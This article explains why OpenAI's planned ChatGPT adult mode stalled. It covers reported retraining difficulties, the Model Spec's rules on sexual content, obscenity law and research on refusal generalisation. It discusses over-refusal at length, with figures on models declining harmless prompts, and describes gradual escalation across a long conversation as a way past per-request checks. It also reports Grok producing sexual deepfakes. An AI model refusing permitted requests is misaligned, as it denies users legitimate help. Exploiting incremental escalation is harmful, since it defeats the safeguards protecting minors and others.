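# Retraining ChatGPT to write erotica while still refusing forbidden sexual content

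## The planned adult mode and the training problem reported in March 2026

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, declines requests for sexually explicit writing in most settings. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would change this for adults who had verified their age. The planned feature was generally called "adult mode", though its internal name was reportedly "Citron mode". OpenAI missed two launch dates and in March 2026 put the feature on hold without setting a third. Most of the reported reasons concerned users' mental health, the protection of minors, and the company's money and reputation. The Financial Times also reported a technical reason, which was that OpenAI had trouble retraining models it had earlier trained to avoid sexual content and keeping illegal material out of the result.

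The adult mode called for a model that would write erotica about consenting adults on request but still refuse forbidden sexual content, above all anything involving minors, and also the non-consensual or illegal acts named in press reports. OpenAI had trained the model's own refusals into it, so editing a policy document or a list of banned topics would not remove them. The company would have to train the model to stop refusing permitted erotica while preserving its refusals of similar but forbidden content.

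### From the announcement to the indefinite hold

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan in a post on X on 14 October 2025. 404 Media, in *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, quoted him explaining that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, which made it worse for the many users who had no such problems. He said "erotica for verified adults" would follow in December. He did not specify what "erotica" would include, as heise online noted in *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.

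The post seems to have surprised OpenAI's staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, Altman gave employees no warning and posted only hours after the company had introduced a new advisory council. The council's task is to help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The billionaire Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others quickly criticized the announcement. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*.

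OpenAI did not launch the adult mode in December. At a briefing on the GPT-5.2 model, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave the first quarter of 2026 as the new date. The company first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. In early March, OpenAI delayed the launch again to work first on its models' intelligence and personalisation. It still planned to release the adult mode but said this would "take more time", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

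The Journal's investigation, published in mid-March, described the mode as still forthcoming. According to Engadget's summary of it, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the mode would produce only text, which an OpenAI spokesperson characterised as smut rather than pornography. According to Reuters reporter Akash Sriram, the Financial Times reported on Thursday 26 March that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

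An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the project was "on hold" with no timeline, according to Business Today, and that the company would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision. When the news agency AFP asked for more, OpenAI had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. Several headlines described the plan as dropped or buried, which went further than what the company had confirmed.

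*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column published in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica on 6 September 2026, described the adult mode as a project that had no launch date but that OpenAI had not cancelled. The existing restrictions still applied to users who asked for erotic content. By then, ChatGPT had a setting called "Reduce sensitive content", which eligible adults could manage. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum that opened with a *Feature Request* for an adult mode, one reply pointed to this setting and added that it was not a separate adult creative mode. There seem to be no later reports of a launch or formal cancellation.

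### How a language model learns to write, and to refuse

What the newspapers reported about training makes sense only against some background on how companies build these models. A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result depends on a very large number of adjustable values, the model's parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and keep adjusting the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

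L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability that the model gave to that token after all the earlier ones. The sum is large when the model gave low probability to what the text in fact contained. Nothing in the formula separates a lawful sentence from an unlawful one, or a decent one from an indecent one. Pretraining on romance novels makes a model better at continuing romance novels, and the same holds for any worse material that the developers failed to remove.

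A model fresh from pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may well produce four more, since questions often come in lists. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model behaves. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically pairs of a request and a good reply. Fine-tuning usually minimises the same quantity as pretraining, but summed only over the tokens of the reply. In other methods, the model writes several replies, people or a second model score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. In the ordinary case, all of these methods adjust the same parameters that pretraining set rather than adding a separate component, so a change in one behaviour can disturb another.

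A refusal is a reply of a sentence or two in which the model declines a request. Refusal training supplies many examples in which the request is for something like explicit sexual writing and the reply declines, until declining becomes the most probable way to begin. Suppose that a model would open its answer to such a request with a refusal 2 per cent of the time before this training and 97 per cent of the time afterwards. The training has made a refusal far more likely, but it has not necessarily removed the model's ability to write the story. No one specified exactly where the refusals should stop, so the refusal boundary, the line between requests the model actually declines and those it answers, depends on the examples and on how the model generalises from them to requests that no example covered.

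One way to build an adult mode would be to post-train such a model again on new examples that answer requests for permitted erotica with a story and still refuse requests in the forbidden categories. The retrained model may keep refusing some permitted requests, or it may refuse forbidden ones less reliably than before.

### What the two newspapers reported about training

According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's investigation, OpenAI was struggling in mid-March to enable erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involve non-consensual behaviour or child sexual abuse, the two most serious things that could go wrong. A company can block such scenarios by training the model to refuse them or by putting a filter around the model, and the claim doesn't show which fell short. Engadget's summary of the same investigation omits this problem and focuses on advisers and age checks.

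The Financial Times also made two separate claims about the training itself. The first is that the retraining was hard, and the outlets that retold its report agree on this in substance. Engadget, in *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, wrote that it was difficult to train models that had previously avoided erotic content. The Next Web, in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), wrote that getting such models to produce explicit material reliably was harder than engineers had expected, while Business Today wrote that the difficulty lay in generating "nuanced adult conversations". These are slightly different problems. Unreliable output suggests that the model sometimes still refused or that its quality varied between requests, whereas a lack of nuance suggests that it complied but wrote badly. However, none of these outlets quotes the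 newspaper's sentence directly, so "reliably" and "nuanced" may be their own additions. All three also paraphrase the same article, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the claim.

The other claim concerns illegal material, and reports differ on whether the problem lay in the models' outputs or the training data. The Next Web reported that when engineers used datasets that included sexual content, the models "also generated outputs involving illegal scenarios", among them bestiality and incest, which proved difficult to filter out. Business Today instead described the challenge as removing such illegal or harmful material from the datasets, and heise online likewise reported that OpenAI struggled to sort illegal content out of the training material. Two other accounts are ambiguous. Engadget wrote that OpenAI struggled with "removing illegal behavior". Axios, in *What OpenAI's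 erotica retreat really means* (2026), described technical problems "in testing", which suggests a problem with the model, but these included trouble removing references to bestiality and incest, which suggests a problem with the dataset.

If the problem was in the training data, OpenAI needed to sort that data better, which would be tedious and perhaps expensive, and possibly no model ever wrote anything it should not have. If the problem was in the model's outputs, it could have had several causes. The training examples may have included forbidden material. Or the examples may have been clean, and teaching the model to stop refusing permitted erotica weakened its other refusals too. The model might also have been drawing on material it learned in pretraining, before anyone planned an adult mode. Better sorting of the new examples would fix only the first of these causes.

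The two readings can both be true. A dataset that nobody managed to clean would be an obvious reason for a model to write such scenes, and The Next Web's own sentence begins with datasets. The dataset reading has slightly more support, since two outlets reported it in different words. The Next Web is also loose with other details. It puts the shutdown of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on a Monday, while Axios and Engadget both say Tuesday. But this evidence is thin, and Axios's phrase "in testing" supports the reading that the model itself wrote such scenes. In both readings, illegal scenarios came with the sexual training material and OpenAI found them hard to remove.

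The sourcing is anonymous throughout. Engadget attributes the technical claims to two people familiar with the matter. The Next Web describes its sources on investors' views the same way, and it is unclear whether they are the same two people. OpenAI confirmed the hold but gave other reasons for it, and the retellings don't report it confirming or denying the account of the training. It came closest to an admission during the early-March delay, when, according to The Decoder, it added that internal concerns and technical challenges had played a role, though "technical challenges" could as easily mean the age checks.

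The two newspapers' lists do not overlap. The Journal names non-consensual scenarios and child abuse, while the Financial Times names bestiality and incest. These may be samples from one longer list of failures, or one list may describe what OpenAI feared and the other what it found. No source in any of the retellings claims that an OpenAI model in development for the adult mode wrote sexual content about minors.

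OpenAI has disclosed almost no technical details. It has not said which models it retrained, whether it worked on the main ChatGPT model or a separate one, or whether it started from a finished model or from an earlier copy that had not yet gone through refusal training. The starting point matters a great deal because only a finished model has refusals to undo. OpenAI also has not disclosed its methods, how much training data it used, or where the data came from. Published fiction, users' conversations and text written by another model would each bring different kinds of unwanted material.

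Outsiders also don't know what failure rate OpenAI measured or what rate it would have accepted, so it is unclear what "hard" means. If an adult mode handled ten million erotic conversations a week and one in a hundred thousand strayed into a forbidden category, there would be a hundred such conversations every week. A company worried about legal liability might not release a model that a research group might call a success.

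### The other reasons for the halt

The plan faced other problems besides training. OpenAI's advisory council, eight researchers and other experts, had unanimously opposed it in January, according to a Journal report cited by Engadget. They expected users to become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and thought minors would find a way in. One member, with earlier suicides of emotionally attached users in mind, spoke of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees asked what erotica had to do with a mission to benefit humanity, and a senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their leaving. The system for estimating users' ages still misclassified too many minors as adults. Investors saw a "relatively small upside", a phrase repeated by The Next Web, and a large risk to the company's reputation. They had a recent example in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company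 xAI, which had produced fake sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that alleged ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It was dropping products, including Sora, to concentrate on coding assistants and business customers, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The training problem probably contributed less to the halt than the investors did. heise online understood the Financial Times to mean that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive, and The Next Web guessed much the same. Gus Hurwitz, an academic at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, told Axios to look at the halt first as "simply a pure business decision". Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* directly quotes only one sentence of the original article, which is about pushback over attachment to AI and over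 minors and doesn't mention training.

The order of events fits this too. OpenAI had told its council in January that it would go ahead regardless, so the advisers' objections alone did not stop it. In early March, when it already faced technical challenges, it chose another delay. It put the feature on indefinite hold only in the week when it was also closing Sora. Had training been the main obstacle, OpenAI would presumably have delayed a third time and promised research on training. Instead, it promised research on how explicit chats affect people, which would not help its engineers retrain the model. The difficulty of retraining may well have made the feature later and more expensive, and so easier to give up, but nothing in the reporting suggests that this difficulty alone would have led to the indefinite hold.

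## Which sexual content was to be allowed and which forbidden

OpenAI has never published the rules that the adult mode was to follow. The closest public text is the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and is revised every few months. In the version of 27 October 2025, issued less than two weeks after Altman promised erotica for verified adults, OpenAI (2025) still told its models not to write erotica. But that version also shows which sexual content the company ruled out for everyone and which it was prepared to allow for some users, and most of what the adult mode had to allow or refuse follows from that.

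### The rules in the Model Spec of October 2025

OpenAI sorts the content that its models should not generate into three tiers. The strictest tier, "prohibited" content, contains only sexual content involving minors. The model must refuse to generate it whether the minors are real or fictional, and must not elaborate on it, justify it or suggest other ways to find it. The model may still discuss the subject in non-graphic educational settings or when someone recounts abuse, but should keep a factual tone. "Restricted" content includes dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data. Erotica, like gore, is "sensitive" content, which the model may write only in appropriate contexts such as science, history, news or art.

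The tiers also differ in what the model may do with text that a user provides. For restricted and sensitive content, OpenAI lets the model translate, summarise, classify or correct that text, even when the model should not write the result from scratch. OpenAI reasons that translating a text adds little danger when the user already has it. A novelist could therefore have the model correct the grammar in an explicit chapter but not write the next one, because the model may not add new disallowed material. This exception does not apply to sexual content involving minors.

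Each rule also has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. No message in a conversation can override a root rule, not even one from OpenAI. Users and outside developers cannot override a system rule either, but OpenAI can by adding a message to the conversation, and it gives the user's age as one reason it might do so. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule, while the rule on erotica is a system rule. As written, the Spec already had room for an adult mode, because OpenAI could relax the erotica rule for adults while keeping the ban on sexual content involving minors for everyone.

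The second rule bars the model from generating "erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, or extreme gore" outside suitable contexts. An adult mode had to allow erotica but keep the ban on depicting illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and a message that just cancelled the rule would have lifted both bans.

OpenAI seems to have had such a split in mind. In a note beside the rule, it said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. It did not extend this to illegal or non-consensual depictions. It also promised a "hard line" against harmful uses such as revenge porn and sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. It is unclear how that line would apply to a text-only mode, where a story can portray a real, named adult as consenting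 to everything in it without that person's actual consent.

The table compares the October 2025 rules with what an adult mode would have needed. The last column is an inference from OpenAI's note and the press reports.

| Content | Rule in October 2025 | Who could relax it | What an adult mode needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Prohibited, even as a translation of the user's own text | No one | Refuse, as before |
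| Illegal or non-consensual sexual acts | Sensitive: only in contexts such as art, science or news | OpenAI | Refuse, as before, outside those contexts |
| Erotica about consenting adults | Sensitive: only in contexts such as art, science or news | OpenAI | Write it for verified adults |

While the full rule was in force, a model hardly had to distinguish between the kinds of content it covered. Explicit stories were banned whether or not the characters consented, so a model that refused on explicitness alone would usually have been right. The exception for art complicates this a little, but OpenAI's example suggests that it meant the exception narrowly. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write something suggestive and leave out the explicit part. In an adult mode, the model can no longer decide by explicitness and has to consider who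 the characters are, how old they are and what they have agreed to, all of which are harder to identify in a text than explicit vocabulary.

### How the rule changed from 2024 to 2026

The first draft of the Spec, in May 2024, had a blunter rule: "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). That label covers anything unsuitable to view at work, including both a love scene and a graphic rape, so training a model to follow the rule would not necessarily teach it to distinguish between them.

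The February 2025 version of the Model Spec introduced the line that makes sexual content involving minors the only prohibited kind. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, described this as a noteworthy change from a stance that had prohibited all sexual content. The label changed more than the behaviour did, because "prohibited" is the name of one tier, and in October 2025 OpenAI still barred erotica by default under another. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), does not mention erotica. It presents the section on limits as a complete account of the reasons for which a model should refuse, so by OpenAI's own standard it was an error for a model to refuse a request that the section did not cover.

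A less visible change followed on 12 September 2025, a month before Altman's post. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the highest level of authority in the Spec had until then ranked equal with the system level. OpenAI renamed it "root" and placed it above the system level. The Spec now formally separated, for the first time, rules that OpenAI could switch off for some users from rules that nobody could switch off. OpenAI did not connect this change with erotica, and most of the update concerned models that take actions on a user's behalf. But an adult mode of the kind OpenAI planned would depend on this separation.

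The notes for the October 2025 version list no change to the sexual rules, but they do list a new root rule against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Because it is a root rule, erotic conversations in an adult mode would have had to obey it as well as the bans on certain scenes. In December 2025, when the adult mode was due to launch, OpenAI instead added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model refuses sexualised roleplay with them. It clarified the guidance on teenagers again in August 2026.

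The latest version of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, seems not to have changed which sexual content is allowed and which is forbidden. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the order of authority was fundamentally the same. So were the "red lines", OpenAI's short list of uses it will never permit, which includes creating child sexual abuse material.

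OpenAI's release note for the update, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention sexual content either. It does mention adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" without listing them, so OpenAI may have reworded the sentence on erotica. A decision to permit erotica for adults would be a much larger change, and after a year of headlines about the adult mode, it would almost certainly have been reported.

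Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI, in explaining what root rules are for, now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable law. This shift bears on the forbidden categories, but it is not obvious what the law forbids in written fiction.

### What "illegal" means for a written story

Press reports on the adult mode referred to illegal scenarios and illegal material. An act can be illegal when depicting it is legal, and the reverse is also possible. People also use "illegal" loosely for whatever a company's rules forbid. In the Spec's sentence, the word describes the sexual activities rather than the depictions, so the rule covers stories about illegal sexual activities even if the stories themselves are legal.

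In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to have sex with an animal or a close adult relative, and most US states have comparable laws. Fiction about adults doing these things is usually legal, because depicting a crime does not by itself make a story criminal. Murder mysteries depict crimes too, and schools teach Sophocles' *Oedipus Rex*, whose plot depends on incest.

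Taken literally, the rule would also forbid much more than OpenAI can have intended. Adultery is still an offence in several US states, though prosecutors almost never act on it. Sex on a train in view of other passengers can be an offence in England, yet OpenAI treats the request in its train example as ordinary erotica. The rule is also unclear about whose law counts. France, for example, does not punish sex between consenting adult siblings. "Illegal" must therefore mean some shorter list of acts, which OpenAI has not published.

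In the United States, the federal definition of child pornography, in section 2256 of title 18 of the US Code, covers visual depictions only. Prose comes under obscenity law. In *Miller v. California* (1973) the Supreme Court set the test that still applies, and a work is obscene only if it meets every part of it:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex;
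- the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

On the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, the Court held that a book with no pictures can be obscene. Section 1462 of title 18 bars people from using an interactive computer service to carry obscene writing across state lines. Prosecutions over text alone are rare, and the best-known recent ones concern children. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man whose website published stories about the sexual abuse of children.

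The law in England and Wales similarly distinguishes images from prose. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and images that resemble photographs. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings and other non-photographic images of children, and the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 covers extreme pornographic images, including those of sex with animals. These offences do not apply to stories told only in prose, but the Obscene Publications Act 1959 can. It forbids publishing material, including text, that taken as a whole tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to read it. The Act provides a defence for publications that serve the public good, including as literature.

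Juries and prosecutors have had trouble applying that test to text. In 2009 prosecutors abandoned a case against a man who had posted a violent sexual story about the members of a real pop group. But in *R v Smith* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that typed messages to one recipient in a private online chat could count as publication. A conversation with a chatbot seems similar, except that no human writes the chatbot's replies. It is unclear whether OpenAI would be the publisher of what its model writes. Parliament had no reason to consider that question in 1959, and the American obscenity statutes do not clearly settle it either.

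The law can also be stricter about depicting a sexual act than about the act itself. The age of consent in the United Kingdom is 16, yet a sexual photograph of a 17-year-old is generally illegal there. So a model could not use even a perfect list of crimes to work out which stories to refuse.

Written scenes of bestiality or incest, which the Financial Times reportedly named, are therefore lawful in both countries if the characters are fictional adults, unless a court finds them obscene. A model that produced such scenes broke OpenAI's policy, but quite possibly no law. The obscenity test could in principle also catch explicit writing about two consenting adults. Stories about minors carry a more serious legal risk, but OpenAI's rule is still wider than the law because it has no exception for literary merit. In both cases, the model had to learn a limit that OpenAI set itself and that no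 statute would have supplied.

### Cases that the wording does not settle

Even if OpenAI had listed every forbidden act, the model would still have to decide whether each requested story contained one, and this is often unclear from the story.

Age is the clearest example because the rule on it is absolute. Many stories never state the characters' ages. OpenAI's own example of a request to refuse gives only a school year, from which the model must infer the character's age. That inference is easy, but a "freshman" is about 14 at an American high school and usually 18 or so at a university, so whether a character is a minor can depend on a detail elsewhere in the text. A description may also contradict the age the user has given, or an adult character may remember being young. Refusing whenever an age is missing would be safe, but the model would then refuse a great deal of permitted erotica,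 because writers seldom state the ages of characters who are plainly adults.

The Spec's general principles conflict in these cases. OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and some reasonable reading of it is acceptable, which favours writing the story. The ban on sexual content involving minors makes no allowance for doubt, which favours refusing. The ban is a root rule and outranks the others, but this helps only once the model has decided that the ban applies, which is unclear in these cases.

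A user can also change a character's age partway through a story. Under the Spec's ordinary rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person, which is sensible when someone is revising a business letter. Here it would let a user turn a child into an adult by changing the number and leaving the rest of the story as it was. The model therefore has to treat such changes with more suspicion than other revisions, but the rule on minors includes no guidance on how to do this. The problem is worse in long conversations. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the system cuts it down, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The model may then no longer receive an age that the user mentioned once, near the beginning.

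Consent is harder to determine than age because it can't be stated as a number. It depends on what the characters know, what they have agreed to, and whether they could have declined. Two characters may agree in one scene to act out a struggle in the next, and a reader who sees only the second scene will take it for an assault. Or a character may sound willing throughout a scene when an earlier chapter has established that the other is threatening them. The same explicit passage can be consensual in one story and not in another, so a model that judges the passage by itself will get one of them wrong.

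Some fiction describes a crime without approving of it. A novel about a survivor of rape may need to describe the rape, and the exception for artistic contexts is meant for such books. Before an adult mode, a model could handle many of these requests by writing the scene without explicit detail, as it did for everyone. Once it writes explicitly for adults, it has to distinguish a scene that conveys the horror of an act from one that offers the act for the reader's pleasure. The two scenes may share the same events and much of the same vocabulary but differ in tone and purpose, and the user may have lied about the purpose. Human editors disagree about this in published novels, so the people who label training examples would probably disagree too.

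A long conversation can also reach forbidden content gradually, without any single request that looks like a violation. Suppose each instalment of a story could be scored from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to forbidden content, with the limit at 60. If the story starts at 20 and each request adds 2, it passes the limit at the twenty-first request, which is no bigger a step than the ones before it. A model that only compares each request with the previous one would miss this. It would have to compare every instalment with the rule, and do so without a score, because real stories don't have one.

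OpenAI addresses this in general terms, saying that the model should not let lower-ranking content, including its own earlier replies, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. After twenty explicit replies, the model should therefore interpret the rule as it did at the start. That is a lot to expect of a language model, since its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. It is also hard to reconcile with cases involving age and consent, where the model can get the answer right only by relying heavily on the earlier conversation. The model has to take the facts of the story from the conversation without letting the conversation change the standards it applies.

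## Why training a model to refuse one topic makes it refuse nearby ones

A model learns to refuse from examples, and every example contains more than what makes the request objectionable. A request for a forbidden story also contains ordinary words, familiar phrasing and harmless plot. Training can link refusal to any of these, so the model also declines other requests that contain them. Researchers have measured how far refusals spread this way and proposed several explanations.

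Most of the experiments used small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which anyone can download and retrain. None involved training a model on erotica. OpenAI's models are presumably much larger, so applying these results to ChatGPT is an inference.

### How developers train a model to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers normally mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not simply learn to decline everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training lowers in a form equivalent to this:

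L(θ) = − α Σ log p_θ(refusal | harmful request) − (1 − α) Σ log p_θ(answer | harmless request)

The first sum is large when the model assigns low probability to refusals of harmful requests, and the second is large when it assigns low probability to helpful answers. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each sum counts. At α = 1, only the first sum counts.

Training on surprisingly few refusals can change a model's behaviour. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and only 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful test prompts, and the smallest to more than 75 per cent. But the models also refused over 20 per cent of harmless prompts that only sounded toxic, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Both results occurred because the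 models generalised from the training refusals to other requests, including harmless ones.

Developers often continue with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the scores that a grader gives its replies. In a common version, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the score for reply y to request x. The second term measures how far the model's reply probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the penalty for moving. If the grader gives high scores to refusals of a certain kind of request, the model will decline such requests more often. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a grader check replies against short rules, which depended on whether the request called for a brief refusal, a gentler one or an answer. Insults and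 threats counted against a refusal, for example. Such a grader can only be as discerning as the policy that sorts the requests.

OpenAI has since moved away from a plain choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company traditionally trained ChatGPT's models to either comply fully or refuse outright. For GPT-5 it introduced a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

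r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the reply is, and s is how well it follows the written policy for the request's category, such as "Erotic". Suppose a user asks for an explicit story that the policy forbids. With invented scores, the explicit story might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a suggestive story without the explicit part 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the reward would favour the suggestive story over the refusal. If the policy later changed to allow explicit stories, a model trained this way might still write suggestive ones for adults who had asked for explicit ones, and a test that only counted refusals would miss this. The experiments described below all count refusals, so they fit OpenAI's older models better than its newer ones.

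### The rule a developer wants and the behaviour a model learns

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for the gap between a rule and a model's behaviour. Within a given topic, H is the set of requests the model should refuse. The target T(x) is 1 if request x is in H and 0 if it is not. The trained model refuses x with probability B(x), which only approximates T(x). Over-refusal means that B(x) is high where T(x) is 0. The opposite error, a low B(x) where T(x) is 1, is more dangerous.

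Two requests can differ by a single word and still fall on opposite sides of the rule. The model's likelihood of refusing tends to change more gradually, so a model trained to refuse forbidden requests often also refuses similar ones that are allowed.

In this notation, an adult mode changes T but not B. For verified adults, T would drop from 1 to 0 on most requests for erotica about consenting adults, but the model would still decline them as often as before, so refusals that had been correct would become over-refusals. OpenAI trained these refusals deliberately, whereas most research on over-refusal concerns unintended refusals. The research is still relevant because it shows how closely a model's behaviour on one request is tied to its behaviour on similar ones.

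López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model that would refuse to write election propaganda or targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 manipulative requests paired with refusals. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9.47 to 84.75 per cent. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, it rose from 2 to 74 per cent, though few of those prompts concern political persuasion. The training also cut the rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent, which would look like a great success without the XSTest results.

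López-Ávila and colleagues also measured B close to the line. They wrote 1,539 pairs of requests in which both requests concerned the same political subject but only one asked for manipulation. A model from a different training run refused 91.88 per cent of the manipulative requests and 32.94 per cent of the legitimate ones. So B fell by about 59 percentage points across a line where T falls by 100. Training on benign neighbours as well narrowed this gap considerably. The study covers one topic and mostly one model, and other models judged the replies, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But as with erotica, the developer wants to forbid part of the subject and allow the rest.

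### Harmless wording that becomes a trigger

Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the parts of a request that a model learns to associate with refusing. One of their training requests asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the training example pairs the refusal with the whole request. The model can therefore also learn to associate refusing with asking for help, making a video or endorsing a product, all of which are harmless.

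To test this, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request at three levels, each further from the original. The table gives the share of these requests refused by an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. Before the experiment, this version refused very little.

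| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| One element dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The last column is the most informative. A model trained only on refusals may decline nearly anything, so its 100 per cent refusal rate is weak evidence about the effect of wording. When the training data also included harmless examples, the refusal rate fell as the requests became less like the training data, as the trigger explanation predicts. But the rewritten requests are also vaguer and may sound less risky, which could explain some of the fall. In a second model, Llama 2, the refusal rate fell from 22.18 to 3.21 per cent across the same levels even before the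 new training.

A toy calculation shows how a trigger can arise. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that request P is permitted and request F is forbidden. Each has ten features, and they share nine, such as the phrasing of the request and the explicitness of the story. The tenth is the fact that decides the case, p in one request and f in the other. A very simple model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, subtracts 4, and converts the resulting score s into a refusal probability:

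B = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Before training, all the weights are 0, so both requests score −4 and B is about 2 per cent. Training the model to refuse F raises the weights of all ten features equally, because nothing in that example marks f as the reason for the refusal. When each weight has reached 0.8, F scores −4 + 8 = 4 and B(F) is 98 per cent. P shares nine of those features and scores 3.2, so B(P) is 96 per cent, although P never appeared in the training. An unrelated request that shares only three features with F scores −1.6, and the model refuses it 17 per cent of the time.

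Suppose the developer then wants to lower B(P) to 5 per cent and keep B(F) at 98 per cent. The two scores must differ by about 7, and only p and f can produce that difference. After the refusal training, they produce a difference of 0.8. A real language model has no such list of features and can represent combinations of facts that this toy model cannot. But two sexual stories that differ only in a character's age or consent pose much the same problem, because they share nearly everything else.

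Triggers do not explain all the refusals that Xue and colleagues found. When they fine-tuned the same Llama 3 model on refusals together with about 22,000 everyday requests and answers, it went on to refuse 95.75 per cent of a set of school maths problems, up from none. Maths problems have little in common with harmful requests, so the model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in general. Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of data left the refusal rate on maths at zero, but raised it from 16.83 to 98.48 per cent on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The penalty for moving away from the reference model may have limited how far the refusals spread, though the experiment did not test its effect separately. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can wrongly include replies that apologise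 and then help.

The wording of the refusals in the training data, like that of the requests, affects how often a model refuses safe prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, observed that these refusals usually combine a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") with an explanation. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, changing only the structure of the refusals. When the stock statement came first, Llama 3.1 properly answered 39 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. That rose to 60 per cent when the statement came last and 71 per cent when the refusals contained only the explanation. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 2 per cent on one test set and rose from 2 to 6 per cent on another.

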